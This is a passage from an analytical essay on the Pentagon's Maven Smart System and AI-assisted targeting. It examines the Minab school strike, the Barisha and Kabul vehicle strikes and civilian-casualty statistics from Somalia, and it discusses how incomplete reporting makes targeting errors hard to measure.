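The evidence for an outdated record is strong, since several news organisations reported it from their own sources. The evidence that speed and overreliance on Maven contributed is weaker because it comes mostly from unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame a machine or another agency. The published accounts do not identify any error by a vision model.

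The main uncertainty is whether planners working without Maven, by hand from the same database, would also have chosen the school. The slower process would have given them more time to look at a recent image, but they would have looked only if their procedures required it or somebody thought to do it.

### Changes to Maven and the unpublished inquiry

Since the strike, Palantir has worked with Central Command and the Pentagon office that runs Maven to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also uses more publicly available information and has stricter rules for refreshing planned targets.

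These changes address the problem at Minab more directly than a better image model would, but Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst sees a flag and removes a school from one strike plan, the old entry can reappear in the next plan unless someone also corrects the database. Users may also be able to dismiss the new flags, as officials reportedly did with the earlier alerts. Requiring a named person to check a recent image before anyone may approve a flagged target would be harder to bypass, though it would slow planning.

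Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders make the decisions. The military is expanding its use of the platform. In 2026 the deputy secretary of defence wrote that the Maven Smart System would become a programme of record, which secures its use across the armed forces.

The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. By 23 October they had announced no release date.

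The US government had not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, while President Trump said he did not think US forces had done it. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US air strike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

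The full report could show whether anyone opened a recent image of the school, how many alerts each reviewer received, and whether Maven ranked the site or only displayed an existing entry. Without those details, software engineers can't tell whether the best remedy is a clearer warning, fewer warnings, or more time and staff to answer them.

### Vehicles in Barisha and Kabul

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. Three farm workers were driving home about 300 m away. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the workers, killing two. The third, Barakat, lost an arm.

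Shabibi doesn't identify the sensor. It was probably a video camera on a drone or another aircraft, because a satellite takes separate pictures and can't follow a car along a road. The vision model seems to have detected the vehicle correctly. A test of object detection alone would count this as a success, even though the people inside were, by Barakat's account, civilians. If he is right, the mistake came afterwards, when someone judged the vehicle to be a threat.

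The US military disputes this and rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results, so the public record doesn't show what the commander saw on screen or what other information he had. But the case illustrates a risk that accuracy figures don't measure. When a detector finds more vehicles, people have more decisions to make about who is in them, possibly during a raid.

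People can make the same kind of mistake without a vision model. On 29 August 2021, a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul after Americans following a car by drone mistook an aid worker for an attacker. The drone's images were sharper and more continuous than any satellite provides, but interpreting them correctly required information they did not contain. The Pentagon accepted responsibility and released details in less than a month.

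### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of US strikes in Somalia. Maven reached Somalia's Baledogle Airbase in December 2017, according to Manson. Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the case mainly concerns drones, not satellites. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts.

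The analysis compares alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

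Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for about 19.

That higher rate could partly be chance. One in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) and one in five (about 31 of 153) differ by six percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Even a clear difference would not be enough to establish the cause, because other things changed at about the same time.

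In March 2017 President Trump declared Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International explains in Democracy Now!'s *The Hidden US Air War* that this replaced a stricter standard, which required near certainty before a strike, with the rules used in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and private contractors took on more work.

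The surge in strikes began before Maven could have caused it. Purkiss (2018) reports in *Civilian Casualties* that the United States carried out at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than three times as many as in the previous year. Maven arrived in the eleventh month of Trump's first year. The looser rules applied to about nine of the 24 months before Maven arrived and to all 24 months afterwards, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from any effect of the software.

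The counts are also uncertain. A discussion in Hiiraan Online describes how hard it is to establish who carried out a strike in Somalia. Broad criteria help reveal covert American attacks, but they can also lead researchers to attribute another force's strike to the United States.

Maven may still have contributed. Its purposes include finding more targets and speeding up targeting, so one would expect more strikes if it worked. A fairer test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. His conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm is better supported, because its supporters also lack the data to show an improvement.

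### Misreadings in monitoring and aid

Outside targeting, most documented misreadings come from studies designed to check a map, such as the field survey after Typhoon Haiyan and the 2026 drone exercise described earlier. People misread the satellite images of Haiyan, while software and badly aligned map data caused the false findings of road damage in the drone exercise. The clearest harm came after Hurricane Laura, when some owners lost their houses because people misread drone images.

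In 2005 a US commission examined why intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq held chemical weapons. Analysts had treated certain tanker trucks in satellite images as a sign of chemical weapons, although such trucks had other uses. They also believed that activity at suspect sites had increased, but part of the apparent increase came from satellites photographing the sites more often. Automated monitoring can repeat this second mistake if it compares detections over time without dividing them by the number of usable images.

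Errors in relief work are harder to trace to a decision. A late delivery of tents may be due to a wrong map, a blocked road or a shortage of trucks, and aid workers in a crisis have little time to find out which. A team sent to an undamaged house may drive on without reporting the false alarm. A damaged house missing from the map is less likely to be discovered, because nobody using the map has a reason to visit it. A small number of published errors would therefore be weak evidence that the maps are safe.

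### Errors that never become incidents

The number of mistakes that the public learns about depends on more than how often software or people are wrong:

published errors = all errors × share discovered × share of those published

Calculating the total number of errors from the published ones requires knowing what share people discovered and what share of those they published. Ten published errors could come from 40 in total if both shares were 50%, or from 1,000 if both were 10%.

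Counts of civilian deaths in Somalia give a rough idea of how incomplete official records can be. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that Airwars counted 71 to 139 civilian deaths since 2007, while the US military acknowledged two. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* later gives 91 to 167 deaths from 37 incidents, while US forces confirm five deaths from five incidents. If the Airwars range is right, the official record covers only 3–5% of the deaths. Not all of these deaths resulted from misidentification, and Airwars may have misattributed some strikes.

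Whether a misidentification is discovered also depends on who was in the building. The Minab strike became known within hours because many children died, parents were at the gate and people filmed the aftermath. If missiles hit an empty warehouse that planners mistook for a depot, there may be no victims and journalists may have no reason to investigate. US and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month. Counting only one known wrong target would give an error rate of less than 0.01%, but if 1% of the targets were wrong, there would be 130, and most could remain unknown.

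Secrecy makes it even harder to judge the role of software. Investigators may establish that a strike killed civilians without learning whether a model detected the target, and if so, with what confidence score. Unassisted analysts also make errors that never become public, so it's impossible to tell from a count of incidents whether AI has made targeting more or less accurate.

A single well-documented case can still show where safeguards fail. Reporting on Minab describes an outdated record, an observation that was not added to it, a neglected no-strike list and warnings that officials bypassed. Measuring how often such failures happen would require logs of every alert, including dismissed ones, and later checks on a random sample of targets, including those nobody has complained about.
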